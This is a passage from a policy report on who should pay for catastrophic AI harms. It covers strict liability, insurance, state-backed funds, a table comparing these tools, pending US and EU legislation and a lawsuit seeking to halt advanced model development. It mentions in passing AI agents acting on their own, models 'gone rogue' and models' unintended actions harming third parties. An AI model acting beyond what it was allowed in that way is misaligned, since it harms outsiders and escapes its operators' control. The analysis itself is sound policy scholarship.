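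Weil rejects the nuclear model, with its cap on liability, for AI. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so the cap does less damage to safety there, but no regulator can yet write rules that would make a very capable AI system safe. He therefore wants developers or their insurers to bear the cost of the worst outcomes. The disagreement comes partly from different aims, because a cap makes sense for a scheme meant mainly to have money ready for victims, and much less sense for one meant to make developers fear the largest disasters.

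### The state as insurer of last resort

A government can't credibly promise to let a vital industry collapse or to ignore the victims of a disaster, so it already insures AI developers for free. This is Trout's main reason for wanting the state to charge them the risk-scaled fee described earlier and, in return, to cover damage beyond what private insurers could pay. Developers would owe the fee even if no near miss ever happened, which fills the biggest gap in Weil's scheme.

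To reward cooperation, the state would divide the fees among safety research projects so that those supported by many developers received much more. Under the usual formula, a project that got $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million in total, while one that got $4 million from a single developer would end up with only $4 million.

If the fees went to research, taxpayers would have to compensate victims. Tran notes that few scholars support fully state-funded schemes, except where the government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. A government that held shares in AI companies would come closer to that exception.

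The tools serve the two aims to different degrees:

| Tool | Does it deter developers? | Does it pay the victims of a disaster? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence suits | Weakly, beyond standard precautions | Only if they prove carelessness, up to the company's assets |
| Strict liability | Yes, up to the company's assets | Yes, up to the company's assets |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Yes, if near misses are likely | No, the money goes to victims of the near miss |
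| Compulsory insurance | Only if insurers check and reward precautions | Yes, up to the policy's limit |
| Catastrophe bonds | Very little at first | Yes, but only hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Price-Anderson cover | Weakly, through shared costs and inspection | Yes, quickly, up to the cap |
| State insurance with risk-based fees | Yes, if the fees follow the risk | Yes, partly at taxpayers' expense |

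### The law in December 2026

No US federal law yet makes AI developers strictly liable for catastrophes or requires them to carry catastrophe insurance. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the Trump administration has said it prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but that experts doubt current law covers AI agents acting on their own. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflict over who would pay.

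Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The draft SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). That would closely fit the Hugging Face case. But a right to sue won't fully compensate the victims of a very large disaster if the company doesn't have enough money, so the law would also need to require insurance.

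Some state proposals would protect developers instead. A bill in Ohio would let licensed private bodies verify AI systems, and courts would presume that the developer was not liable for the kinds of harm the check covered. A victim could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer had, for example, hidden a serious risk. Such a law might encourage testing, but it would shift losses back to victims whenever the testers missed something.

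The European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. Its revised rules on defective products now cover software, but a legal scholar quoted by CSIS thinks they keep the limits that made the old rules largely ineffective. Incidents involving AI agents have since revived calls for a European liability law. Jahangir (2026) discusses these calls with a supporter of such a law in the European Parliament in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

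Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco on 12 November that goes further than any of these proposals. According to Claims Journal, they are asking the court to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. Courts have little precedent for such a broad order. It would not compensate anyone, but it is meant to prevent a loss that no damages award, insurance policy or fund could repay.
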